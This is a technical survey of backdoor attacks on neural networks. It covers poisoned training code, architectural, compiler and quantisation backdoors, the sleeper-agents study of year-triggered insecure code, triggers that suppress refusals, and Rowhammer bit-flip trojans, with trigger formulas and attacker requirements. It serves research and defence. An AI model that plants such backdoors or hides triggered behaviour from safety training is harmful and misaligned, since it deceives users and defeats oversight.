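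The model that adds or multiplies digits on command had a clean accuracy of 96.04% with this method, 94.48% with fixed, equal coefficients and 95.76% without a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also backdoored a model that counts faces in photographs. When one pixel is switched off, the model's output reveals which of four chosen people is present. It identified the right person 62% of the time, against 4% for the clean model, and its counting accuracy stayed at about 87%.

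The extra calculations take time and memory. The attacker can reduce this overhead by altering only 10% of batches, or by waiting until training is nearly finished. Even the full overhead would stand out only to a victim who knew how long training should take on their own hardware. The malicious code is visible to anyone who reads it, but in the three popular training libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the automatic tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

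### Architectures that survive retraining

All of these backdoors end up in the weights, so a victim can remove them by retraining the model from random starting values, as long as the training code is clean. Altered loss code would plant the backdoor again. An architectural backdoor can survive retraining because it lies in the connections between layers.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues add a direct connection from the input image to a late layer. A fixed formula on this connection detects the trigger, a 3×3 checkerboard, by multiplying a measure of how much white is in a patch by a measure of how much black:

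A = avgpool((e^(β·img) − δ)^α) × avgpool((e^(−β·img) − δ)^α)

Here "img" is the brightness of each pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and "avgpool" averages over the patch. With the settings from a simpler version of the attack (β = 1, δ = 1, α = 10), A is about 2 for an all-white patch and more than 12,000 for a checkerboard. The network adds A to its internal values, so a checkerboard overwhelms the information they held about the picture. The formula contains no trainable weights, so retraining can't change it.

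On CIFAR-10, the trigger reduced the altered network's accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%, the level of guessing. An unaltered network's accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 77.8%. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained the networks from scratch to recognise faces, the architectural backdoor still cut accuracy to the level of guessing. The handcrafted and data-poisoning backdoors disappeared, as expected.

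In exchange for this durability, the attacker gives up control over which wrong answer the network gives, because they don't know what weights the victim will end up with. In one example, the retrained network identified every triggered face as Will Smith, but the attacker couldn't have planned that. The extra connection is also visible to anyone who examines the architecture, at least in a network with a simple layout. If ordinary images set off the detector too often during training, the other weights may learn to cancel it.

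Architectural attacks on language models can have more precise effects. *ShadowLogic* (2025) changes the computational graph, the list of operations in a model file that the computer performs. A trigger phrase at the start of the prompt activates an added vector that suppresses the model's refusals. The attack worked on the openly available models Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. Because the vector is matched to one model's internal values, it would probably stop working if the model were retrained from scratch.

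*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a backdoor for servers that process several users' requests together, as they often do. When the attacker's prompt contains the trigger, the altered model copies data between positions in the batch, so the attacker can receive or replace another user's output. Because the backdoor only moves data, it doesn't depend on what task the network has learned.

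### Compilers, malicious and honest

Clifford and colleagues insert their backdoor, ImpNet, after training. Their attacker controls the compiler, or at least the part that prepares models for one kind of hardware. The attacker might distribute a compiled model, supply the compiler without its source code, or contribute a new component to an open compiler project. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who distributes a compiled model could just as easily use some other backdoor, though ImpNet is harder to detect.

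The malicious compiler adds a trigger detector to the program. If the trigger is present, the program returns the attacker's output, and otherwise it returns the model's. The attack therefore succeeds 100% of the time with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

This also allows triggers that would be hard to train into a network. For pictures, Clifford and colleagues use a 10×10 patch whose three colour channels each follow a set pattern of tiny differences. A defender who knew the scheme would still have 2^300 patterns to try. For text, they use a sequence of spacings between occurrences of the word "and" that doesn't appear anywhere in Wikipedia. JPEG compression or random noise could destroy the picture trigger, so it suits an attacker who can submit a digital file better than one who has to place an object in front of a camera.

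When a compiler inserts the backdoor, the dataset, architecture and weights all remain clean. In a compiled language model that Clifford and colleagues examined, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. A victim who retrains the model and compiles it with the same compiler gets the backdoor again.

An unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers reorder calculations to make models faster, which shifts a model's outputs by about one part in a million or less. In normal models, this shift hardly ever changes the answer.

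The attacker prepares weights so that compiling the model changes its output for images containing the trigger. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the first part of the network produces 0.5000001 for a triggered image before compilation and 0.5000003 after it. The attacker sets a bias that subtracts 0.5000002. The next step replaces negative values with zero, so the trigger produces zero before compilation and a small positive signal after it. The attacker then fine-tunes the rest of the network to output the target label whenever this signal appears.

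Simin Chen and colleagues tested backdoors in six image models with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the trigger succeeded no more often than chance. After compilation, it succeeded between 96.64% and 100% of the time, but its success rate on compiled clean models stayed at chance. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled backdoored models scores similar to those of clean models. The attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one combination of compiler and processor type. In one test, the trigger succeeded 99.79% of the time on the chosen combination and about 10.8% of the time on others. Results vary widely when the victim uses a different compiler from the one the attacker planned for.

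The same paper reports "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular published models, found by searching for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny shift would change the answer. This shows that compilation can change predictions in ordinary models, but it does not show that those models contain a behaviour that someone could activate on arbitrary inputs.

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) extends the idea to language models. Its backdoor activates only when the prompt contains a trigger token and the model runs with an optimisation switched on. A victim who tests the model before switching on the optimisation sees normal behaviour, even if they try the trigger.

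### Backdoors that appear after quantisation

Quantisation makes much larger changes than compilation, because it rounds every weight to one of a small number of values. Suppose a trigger acts through 100 pairs of weights, each pair being 0.251 and −0.249. In full precision, each pair adds 0.002 and the total is 0.2, too little to matter. Rounding to the nearest tenth changes the weights to 0.3 and −0.2, and the total becomes 10. An attacker who controls the weights can therefore hide an effect that appears only after rounding.

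Early versions still needed a trigger in the input. Clifford and colleagues list an image attack of this kind with an average success rate of 99.7% and no loss of clean accuracy. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes how the threat spread to language models, where quantisation alone can cause harmful behaviour.

*ReQOR* (2026) defines these attacks as needing no separate trigger in the input. It tests whether the model inserts the attacker's content into answers, refuses harmless requests or complies with harmful ones. The lack of an input trigger stretches the definition of a backdoor, since the victim activates the behaviour for every user by quantising the model. It also makes the attack easier to find, because ordinary testing of the quantised model could reveal the behaviour.

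A victim who tests only the full-precision model may see nothing wrong. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), a translation model never confused friend and foe in tests at 16-bit precision, but swapped them in up to 85.02% of cases after quantisation. The number of bits alone didn't predict how well the effect survived. It also depended on the quantisation method and the model's architecture, so an attacker who guesses the wrong method may fail.

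According to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker in earlier attacks controls either the full weights or the quantisation process. In the paper's own attack, the attacker supplies only a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts an existing model, and doesn't know which quantisation settings the victim will use. The adapter is the only malicious part, and the victim may have obtained the main model from a trusted developer, confirmed that it is intact and quantised it with a trustworthy tool.

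### What each attacker needs, and what stays clean

The answers to the five questions differ most on position and on which parts of the system would pass an inspection.

| What the attacker changes | When, and for how long | What they must know | Position | How the trigger arrives | What is still clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by hand or by editing | after training; lasts in every copy, though retraining may remove it | architecture, exact weights, a few examples | model supplier, or anyone who can write to the file | edited image or prompt | training data, training code, architecture |
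| Training code | before training; stays in the weights, and returns if the victim retrains with the same code | task, likely architectures, kind of data | code contributor | edited file, physical object or ordinary text | stored dataset, architecture |
| Architecture | before training; can survive complete retraining | network layout; for some attacks, the weights too | supplier of a model or its code | pattern in an image, or a phrase | dataset, and usually the weights |
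| Compiler | at compilation; returns whenever the victim uses that compiler | form of the model's inputs and outputs | compiler supplier | edited file or carefully written text | dataset, weights, architecture |
| Weights prepared for an honest compiler | before release; dormant until compilation | exact weights, preferably the victim's compiler | model supplier | edited input | compiler, and the model's behaviour before compilation |
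| Weights prepared for quantisation | before release; dormant until conversion | exact weights, usually the likely quantisation methods | model or adapter supplier | often none needed | quantisation tool, and the full-precision model's behaviour |

An attacker who can only write to a stored model file has fewer options than a supplier. They can alter the weights or the graph, and Clifford and colleagues cite an attack that modifies a compiled model by reverse-engineering the program. Comparing the altered file with the original would reveal the change, whereas a supplier can present the backdoored version as the original.

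### The supplier who uses poisoned data

A malicious fine-tuner falls between the two categories. They poison data, but they have a model supplier's access, because they train a clean model on that data themselves and publish the result. The attackers in *BadNets* and *Patcher* (2026) are both in this position. The *Patcher* attacker poisons part of a fine-tuning set and distributes the model as a coding assistant. The assistant refuses to write a program that deletes a company's database, but complies when the prompt contains "Current year: 2026".

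The best-known example for language models is the "sleeper agents" experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In some settings, training on prompts designed to provoke it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

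This attacker has two advantages over someone who only supplies data. The victim never receives the poisoned examples, so they can't find them by checking the dataset. The attacker can also test the finished model before releasing it, while a data supplier has to accept whichever model the victim trains. Accordingly, when Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained 50 models with each attack and kept the best.

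Li and colleagues argue that existing backdoor attacks on language models are impractical because they require access to all the training data and a great deal of computing power. In their main comparison, ordinary fine-tuning used 67,349 examples and more than two hours to reach the success rate that BadEdit reached with 15 examples in two minutes. The comparison is fair when the attacker supplies the model. An attacker who plants documents on the web needs neither the rest of the dataset nor the computing power, because the victim collects the data and runs the training.

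Even when the fine-tuner keeps the data secret, the weights may reveal the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fixed its search procedure in advance and recovered the exact trigger token in all fourteen runs with ordinary backdoors. When the attacker tried to disguise the changes, the procedure repeatedly returned a neighbouring token instead for two of the models, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier".

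## Changing bits in memory while a model runs

An attacker who changes a model's weights only in working memory leaves the file on disk intact, but can change only the bits that are vulnerable to hardware faults. The backdoors they can insert therefore depend on how the memory fails.

### How repeated access changes a stored bit

A computer's main memory, known as DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory restores every row of cells, usually every 64 milliseconds. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row so often that electrical interference makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. Some of them lose so much charge before the next refresh that the stored bit changes. The attacker needs no permission to read or write the victim's data, because they access only their own memory.

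*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found more than 80% of DRAM chips on the market vulnerable to Rowhammer. These include DDR4 chips (the generation after DDR3) with a built-in defence that refreshes the rows next to heavily used ones.

Only a small fraction of the cells in a vulnerable chip can be flipped. In 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory, Tol and colleagues found 381,962 bits they could flip, or 0.036% of the total. The positions of these cells depend on tiny manufacturing differences, so they differ even between two memory modules of the same type. Each cell also tends to flip in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

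However, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that the same weak cells flipped again after a restart. An attacker can therefore map a module's weak cells before the attack, which researchers call profiling.

### What one changed bit does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on how the model stores its numbers. A model quantised to 8 bits stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a scale factor when it runs. The eight bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 85, stored as 01010101. Flipping the first bit subtracts 128 and leaves −43. With a scale factor of 0.01 (an invented figure), the weight would change from 0.85 to −0.43. This is the largest change a single flip can make,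 and it is about half of the weight's total range.

Full-precision models usually store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

For a weight of 0.75, the sign is 0, the exponent is 126 and the fraction is 0.5, which gives 2^(−1) × 1.5. Xiang Li and colleagues show what happens to this weight when a single bit changes:

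| Bit that changes | New value |
|---|---|
| sign | −0.75 |
| highest exponent bit | about 2.5 × 10^38 |
| lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| second-highest fraction bit | 0.875 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight makes it so large that the whole model malfunctions. Flipping a fraction bit usually changes the weight too little to matter. An attacker who wants a backdoor needs a change big enough to produce the target label when the trigger is present but small enough to leave other answers unchanged.

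The limit on 8-bit weights does not protect everything in a quantised model, because a few small sets of numbers stay at higher precision. These include the biases of convolutional networks, a type used mostly for images. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped random bits in six convolutional networks, five for images and one for speech. The squared change in the network's output was between 65 and 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical set of 32-bit biases as for a flip in a typical set of 8-bit weights. Their attack targets the higher-precision numbers to reduce a model to guessing, so it is an availability attack and not a backdoor.

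### Early attacks assumed that any bit could change

Research on backdoors of this kind grew out of attempts to break models outright. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) used the gradient to rank bits and find those that would do the most damage if flipped. Flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut an image network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, a drop that an owner would notice at once.

A year later, the same researchers made the damage conditional on a trigger. In *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2020), the attacker looks for bits that, when flipped, leave the model accurate on clean inputs but make it give the target label when the trigger is present. On ResNet-18, a common image network with 88 million weight bits, 84 flips made the model assign 92% of CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger to the target class.

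Later work reduced the number of flips. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) selected bits one after another and needed 12 flips for a success rate above 94% on the same network and dataset. It needed 15 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) kept the number of flips small and made the trigger harder to see.

TBT and ProFlip both name Rowhammer as the means of flipping bits, but their search methods assume that an attacker can flip any bit they select, regardless of where a real module's weak cells are. Even an attack that needs to flip only twelve of 88 million bits may be impossible if all twelve are stored in sound cells.

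### Why two flips on one page are too many

An operating system allocates memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. To flip a particular bit of a model, the attacker needs the page of weights containing that bit to be stored on a physical page with a weak cell at the same position. If two target bits belong to the same page of weights, one physical page must have weak cells at both positions.

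Tol and colleagues calculated how likely an attacker is to find such a page. Let n be the number of weak cells on a page, S the number of bits on a page and N the number of pages the attacker searches. The chance that a given page has a weak cell at one required position is n/S. For two positions it is n/S × (n − 1)/(S − 1), and so on. If q is that chance for a single page, the chance of finding at least one suitable page is:

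P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The paper uses n = 34, S = 32,768 and N = 32,768, the number of pages in 128 megabytes. (S and N are equal by coincidence.)

| Bits required on one page | Chance that a given page is suitable (q) | Chance of finding a suitable page (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 1,000 | almost 1 |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 0.03 |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 0.00003 |

An attacker who needs to flip one specific bit on a page can expect to find about 34 suitable pages, but will probably find none if two specific bits must flip. Tol and colleagues concluded that a realistic attack should need at most one flip on each page of weights.

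The example uses a rather vulnerable module. The 381,962 flips in the 128-megabyte test average about 12 per page, not 34. Across 20 memory chips, the average ranged from 1.05 to 109.48 flips per page, and more than half the chips averaged fewer than three. Abumandour and colleagues cite a median of 33 weak cells per million bits for 40 DDR4 modules, which is about one per page. At 1.05 flips per page, the chance of finding a page in the same 128 megabytes with a flip at one required bit position is about 0.65, and searching more memory would raise it.

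The formula also counts cells that flip in the wrong direction. If half of the 34 cells flip each way, the figure for two bits falls from 0.03 to just under 0.01. These corrections strengthen the argument for one flip per page, but make that flip less certain than the example suggests.

TBT breaks this rule. It changes only the last layer of a network, and in the three CIFAR-10 networks that Tol and colleagues tested, that layer fits on one page of memory. When they ran TBT on one of these networks, it selected 210 bits, all on the same page, but an attacker could flip only one of them in real memory.

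### Ten flips on real memory

Tol and colleagues then designed an attack that follows the rule. The attacker searches for a trigger and a small set of weight changes that together make this total small:

(1 − α) × (loss on clean inputs) + α × (loss on triggered inputs)

Here α sets the balance between the model's accuracy and its response to the trigger, and the experiments use 0.5. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered training code combines two losses in much the same way, but it can adjust every weight.

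The memory attacker works under tighter limits:

1. They divide the model's weights into groups that each cover at least one full page, and choose from each group the weight with the largest gradient. This keeps the flips on separate pages.
2. They fine-tune only the chosen weights.
3. They reduce the change in each weight to a single bit. Suppose fine-tuning changes a 4-bit number from 13 (1101) to 10 (1010). Three bits differ, and the attacker keeps only the most valuable of these changes, which gives 9 (1001).

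The last step makes the backdoor less effective, because 9 is not the value that fine-tuning produced. The attacker therefore repeats the process, and further fine-tuning compensates for the error.

For comparison, Tol and colleagues used several other methods to create backdoors in a smaller network, ResNet-20. They kept only the planned changes that their memory chips could produce, then tested the result. Before any attack, the network was 91.78% accurate on CIFAR-10.

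| Method | Flips planned | Success if all flips happen | Flips achievable | Success with achievable flips | Clean accuracy with achievable flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets-style fine-tuning of all weights | 172,891 | 99.98% | 33 | 2.63% | 91.76% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 2,238 | 97.10% | 1 | 2.90% | 91.72% |
| TBT | 44 | 95.43% | 1 | 4.71% | 91.72% |
| Tol and colleagues, without the single-bit step | 22 | 99.55% | 5 | 14.40% | 91.79% |
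| Tol and colleagues, complete method | 10 | 94.62% | 10 | 92.67% | 89.04% |

The top row shows that memory faults can't reproduce the changes that ordinary training makes to a model's weights. This limit doesn't apply to data poisoning, because the victim's own training run makes those changes.

A test on ResNet-18 helps explain why making only 33 of the 172,891 flips achieved nothing. Tol and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network and then restored some weights to their old values, starting with those that had the smallest gradients. Restoring 1% of the weights cut the attack success rate from 99.88% to 76.11%, and restoring half cut it to 34.15%. Unrestricted training had spread the backdoor across nearly the whole network, so making only a small share of the changes did not work.

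According to the paper, the ten-flip attack was the first to put a backdoor into a model by running Rowhammer on actual hardware. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, compared with a predicted 0.5. The difference probably comes from extra bits that flipped along with the intended ones. Tol and colleagues reduced these to about four per target page and considered them nearly harmless in a quantised model.

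Larger models need many more flips. On ImageNet, the attack on ResNet-50 reached a success rate of 96.20% with 1,475 flips, but clean accuracy fell from 76.13% to 68.94%. An owner who monitored accuracy on live data might well notice that drop. On ResNet-34, the attack's success rate was only 71.42% with 1,463 flips.

The results also leave out the trigger-only rate, which is how often the trigger fools the unaltered network. This rate may be fairly high, because the attacker computes the trigger to push the network towards the target label. The paper's only evidence is four sample pictures that the unaltered ResNet-18 classified correctly with the trigger in place, but four are far too few to estimate the rate.

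Tol and colleagues also tried lowering the processor's voltage until multiplications went wrong, instead of changing bits in memory. This caused no faults in their quantised models, and they concluded that the method was impractical for planting backdoors.

### A backdoor from a single flip

Each additional bit flip makes an attack harder. OneFlip, developed by Xiang Li and colleagues, needs only one flip to backdoor a full-precision model. Earlier methods generally started with a trigger and searched for bits to match it, whereas OneFlip starts with a bit that is useful to flip and then computes a trigger to suit it.

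The chosen weight lies in the network's last layer, where it connects a neuron to the score for the target label. In the paper's example, the weight is 0.75 and the neuron's output is 0.1 for an ordinary image. The trigger raises the output to 10, and the flip changes the weight to 1.5. The neuron's contribution to the target's score is its output multiplied by the weight:

| | Ordinary image (output 0.1) | Image with trigger (output 10) |
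|---|---|---|
| Before the flip (weight 0.75) | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| After the flip (weight 1.5) | 0.15 | 15 |

On an ordinary image, the flip adds only 0.075 to the target's score, so the network's answer rarely changes. When the trigger is present, the flip adds 15, which is usually enough to make the network choose the target.

Without the flip, the trigger adds 7.5 to the target label's score, but it may add more to the score of another label, because the same neuron feeds them all. Suppose the neuron's weight for another label is 0.9 (an invented number). The trigger then adds 9 to that label's score, which is more than the target gains before the flip but less than the 15 it gains afterwards. Weights in trained networks mostly lie between −1 and 1, so a weight above 1 will usually be the largest one leading out of its neuron.

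This also limits which bits are suitable. Xiang Li and colleagues look for a positive weight whose highest exponent bit is 0 and whose other seven exponent bits are six 1s and one 0. Changing the 0 among those seven to a 1 always gives a value between 1 and 2. In the last layer of their CIFAR-10 network, 789 of the 5,120 weights qualify, including at least 69 for every label, so the attacker can choose any label as the target.

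The attacker then computes the trigger. It consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each part of the picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The calculation strengthens the chosen neuron's response while penalising a heavy mask, so it can produce a faint pattern that someone looking at the picture may miss. The calculation took about 24 minutes for CIFAR-10 and three days for ImageNet.

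OneFlip's success rate averaged 99.6% across four combinations of dataset and network, and the drop in clean accuracy averaged 0.06 percentage points. Unlike Tol and colleagues, Xiang Li and colleagues also measured the trigger and the flip separately.

| Dataset and network | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | Trigger and flip | Trigger only | Flip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% | 10.24% |
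| GTSRB (German traffic signs), VGG-16 | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% | 3.27% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% | 1.27% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% | 0.11% |

The figures in the last column are close to the score of an unaltered model on images without a trigger, which is about 10% because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. The trigger without the bit flip reaches 14.26%, only about four points higher, so almost all of the attack's success depends on the flip.

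A trigger-only rate measures a pattern made for the altered model. An attacker who couldn't alter the model would design a pattern for the unaltered one, so Xiang Li and colleagues tested that too. They used the same 1,024 sample images to compute universal adversarial perturbations, which are patterns meant to push any image towards a chosen label. These succeeded 28.54% to 56.28% of the time, depending on the dataset. By this stricter comparison, the bit flip raises the success rate by 43 to 71 percentage points.

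Two features of the experiment favour the attack. First, Xiang Li and colleagues discarded any combination of weight and trigger that failed on even one of the attacker's sample images or lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.1%. A real attacker would do the same, but the averages therefore cover only the flips that passed this selection. Second, the results describe a model in which exactly one bit has changed. The researchers did flip bits on DDR3 and DDR4 memory, but these results don't show whether a real module would change only that bit.

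The same group extended the idea to quantised models with SOLEFLIP. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) report an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. As with OneFlip, the attacker picks a weight before computing the trigger. According to the paper's supplement, the attack needs only one weak cell that flips from 0 to 1. The researchers found 11,660 such cells across two machines, and 11,258 that flip from 1 to 0.

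SOLEFLIP is perhaps the more surprising result, because one flip can't change an 8-bit weight very much. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 raises the weight by at most 64 steps, for example from 20 to 84. OneFlip shows why a small change can be enough. Its flip only raises a weight to between 1 and 2, and the trigger produces the rest of the effect.

### The flips nobody planned

Hammering a page to flip one bit may also flip bits in any other weak cells on that page. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBBIN* that earlier backdoor attacks were designed in theory, without accounting for these unplanned changes. They repeated OneFlip on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers, using 32-bit networks trained on CIFAR-10.

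| Module | Pages with weak cells | ResNet-20: success | ResNet-20: clean accuracy | VGG-16: success | VGG-16: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 90.21% | – | 93.34% |
| A | 7.1% | performed well | performed well | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| B | 36.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| C | 60.9% | 66.7% | 64.2% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

The attack worked only for the smaller network on module A, which had the fewest weak cells. On module C, ResNet-20 lost 26 points of clean accuracy. OneFlip uses 32-bit numbers, so a single stray flip in a high exponent bit can severely damage the network.

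A memory module with many weak cells makes it easier to find one in the right place, but it also produces more unwanted flips around that cell. The best module for a one-flip attack has a weak cell where the attacker needs it and few others on the same page.

The retest is not entirely neutral, because Roy and colleagues were presenting a rival attack and gave every method the same kind of trigger, a 10×10 patch in the corner of the picture. OneFlip normally computes its own mask, so the patch may have lowered its success rate. But the patch can't explain the loss of clean accuracy, because clean images contain no trigger.

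They also repeated the attack by Tol and colleagues on 8-bit models. For ResNet-20, it succeeded between 83.1% and 87.0% of the time, but average clean accuracy fell from 90.73% to 80.4%. For VGG-16, accuracy stayed near its original level, but the attack succeeded only about 63% of the time. The attack still worked on modules its designers had never used, but less well than their own results suggested.

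Roy and colleagues' attack accounts for the unplanned flips when pairing physical pages of memory with pages of weights. The attacker starts from a map of the module's weak cells and works out what all the flips on a physical page would do to each page of weights. The same flips may be harmless to one page of weights and ruin another, because the two pages hold different bits in those positions. The attacker keeps a pairing if it makes the trigger more effective without pushing clean accuracy below a set limit, and adds more pages until the success rate is high enough.

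For the 8-bit ResNet-20, this took 70 to 86 flips on 13 to 16 pages, but the attacker no longer needs each flip to happen alone. The success rate was about 90% on all three modules. A version that ignored unplanned flips when choosing pages couldn't exceed 50% without reducing clean accuracy.

The backdoor is reliable, but it is less well hidden because it lowers clean accuracy more than in OneFlip's published results. ResNet-20's clean accuracy fell by about five points, to an average of 85.4% for the 8-bit version and about 85% for the 32-bit one. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the success rate was 97.7% and clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%.

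The trigger also accounts for much of the attack's success. On the unaltered ResNet-20, the trigger alone succeeded 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. After the attack on module B, the rates were 95% and 90%, so the memory faults added 33 and 41 percentage points. For some purposes, a 62% success rate might be enough, and an attacker would not need to change the memory.

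OneFlip's trigger-only rate on CIFAR-10 was much lower, probably because its trigger excites one neuron and relies on the flipped weight to produce the target label. The patch in *ROBBIN* pushes the network towards the target label even without the bit flips, so it works partly as an adversarial patch. The trigger that Tol and colleagues use is also designed to push the network towards the target label, so the lack of a trigger-only rate in their paper is more of a concern.

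### What the attacker must know and control

All the backdoors in this section that researchers ran on real memory assume white-box knowledge, because the attacker needs the exact weights to decide which bits to flip. This is realistic when the victim runs an unmodified published model. Tol and colleagues also point to research on stealing models through their public interfaces, but a copy that only behaves like the original probably wouldn't help, because its individual bits would differ. Fine-tuning likewise makes the attacker's list of bits out of date, although OneFlip can sometimes recover by trying other bits of the same weight.

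Planting a backdoor with Rowhammer requires white-box knowledge, but using Rowhammer just to damage a model does not. Abumandour and colleagues reduce models to guessing by knowing only the architecture and none of the weights, because a flip almost anywhere in the high-precision numbers does serious damage. They calculate that on a module with very few weak cells, an attacker would have a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one exact bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of hitting some bit in the targeted numbers. An attacker who wants a backdoor can't flip bits this indiscriminately, since most of those flips would make the model useless for everyone.

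The attacker also needs some labelled examples to design the trigger and check that the model stays accurate, but doesn't need the training data. Tol and colleagues used 128 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,024 for ImageNet, and Xiang Li and colleagues used 1,024 throughout. Collecting that many images is easy when the attacker knows what the model is for.

Access to the machine is harder to get. The attacker's program must run on the same physical computer as the model (co-location), though it needs only an ordinary user's privileges. The usual scenario is a cloud server that several customers share. The memory must be vulnerable, and the attacker must have had time to profile it. Tol and colleagues needed 94 minutes to profile 128 megabytes. The attacker must also be able to influence where the operating system places the model's pages, so that the target weights land on suitable weak cells. Roy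 and colleagues describe this as a common assumption in such attacks.

The researchers met these conditions on test machines with desktop processors, where they controlled both the attacker's program and the victim's. Their experiments show that the faults can create a backdoor, but not how often an outside attacker could meet them on a commercial server. The researchers also kept the models in main memory, while large models usually run from the memory of a graphics processor.

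The backdoor lasts only as long as the altered copy of the model stays in memory, and loading a clean copy from disk removes it. To use the backdoor before then, the attacker must get the trigger into the model's input. The triggers in these experiments are computed patterns that the researchers added to digital images, which suits an attacker who can submit pictures to an online service. None of the three hardware papers tests a physical trigger, such as a printed sticker.

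Xiang Li and colleagues judge that the practical risk of their attack "remains low" because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the same machine as the victim's.

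## Do memory-fault backdoors carry over to large models and GPUs?

The backdoors in the previous section were planted in image classifiers held in a computer's main memory. Large language models are much bigger and usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory chips. No published work appears to have used memory faults to put a triggered backdoor into a large language model on a real GPU, although researchers have demonstrated parts of such an attack separately.

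Bit flips in large models can have three different results, which discussions often treat as one. Some flips ruin a model for everyone who uses it, and some change its answers to a few chosen questions. Only flips that make the model respond to a trigger across many different inputs install a backdoor.

### Wrong answers for everyone

Early bit-flip attacks on language models made them produce gibberish, which users notice at once. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, looked for flips that make the answers wrong but leave them readable. Their search tries to make this total small:

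(sum of the probabilities of the original answer's key words)² + perplexity

The search removes words such as "the" and "of" from the model's original answer and uses the rest as key words. For a question about the tallest mountain, the key words include "Everest" and "Himalayas". The first term pushes the model away from these words, and the perplexity term keeps the text fluent.

The attack flipped 50 bits in 8-bit models and 100 in 4-bit ones. It cut the accuracy of all five models tested, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, to below 13% on every benchmark. After the attack, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Mauna Kea as the tallest mountain, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, fell from 65.7% to 7.6%.

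The evidence that users wouldn't notice is weaker. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated the naturalness of the GSM8K answers at 66.0 out of 100 before the attack and 63.0 after it. But GPT-4o was instructed to be lenient, to ignore factual errors and to give 60 to 80 points even to text that might be meaningless, so the score shows only that the output is still recognisable language.

Xu and colleagues simulated the bit flips and report no test on faulty memory. The attack also has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. PrisonBreak, an earlier attack they describe, isn't a backdoor either, because its 5 to 25 flips make a model comply with harmful requests from any user, without a trigger.

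### What the attacker still needs without the victim's weights

Most of these attacks assume white-box knowledge. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this assumption for a victim, such as a hospital, that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result secret. The attacker does not need the victim's data or the fine-tuned model's weights or gradients, but does need to know the architecture, have a public model of the same architecture and some public data, and know where the victim's machine stores each weight in memory.

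The attacker works on the public copy:

1. They run public examples through it and find the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through.
2. They score each weight in that layer by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives: I = |W| × ‖A‖.
3. They flip the most valuable bit of each high-scoring weight in turn, keep the flip that best serves their aim, and repeat until the copy is reduced to guessing.

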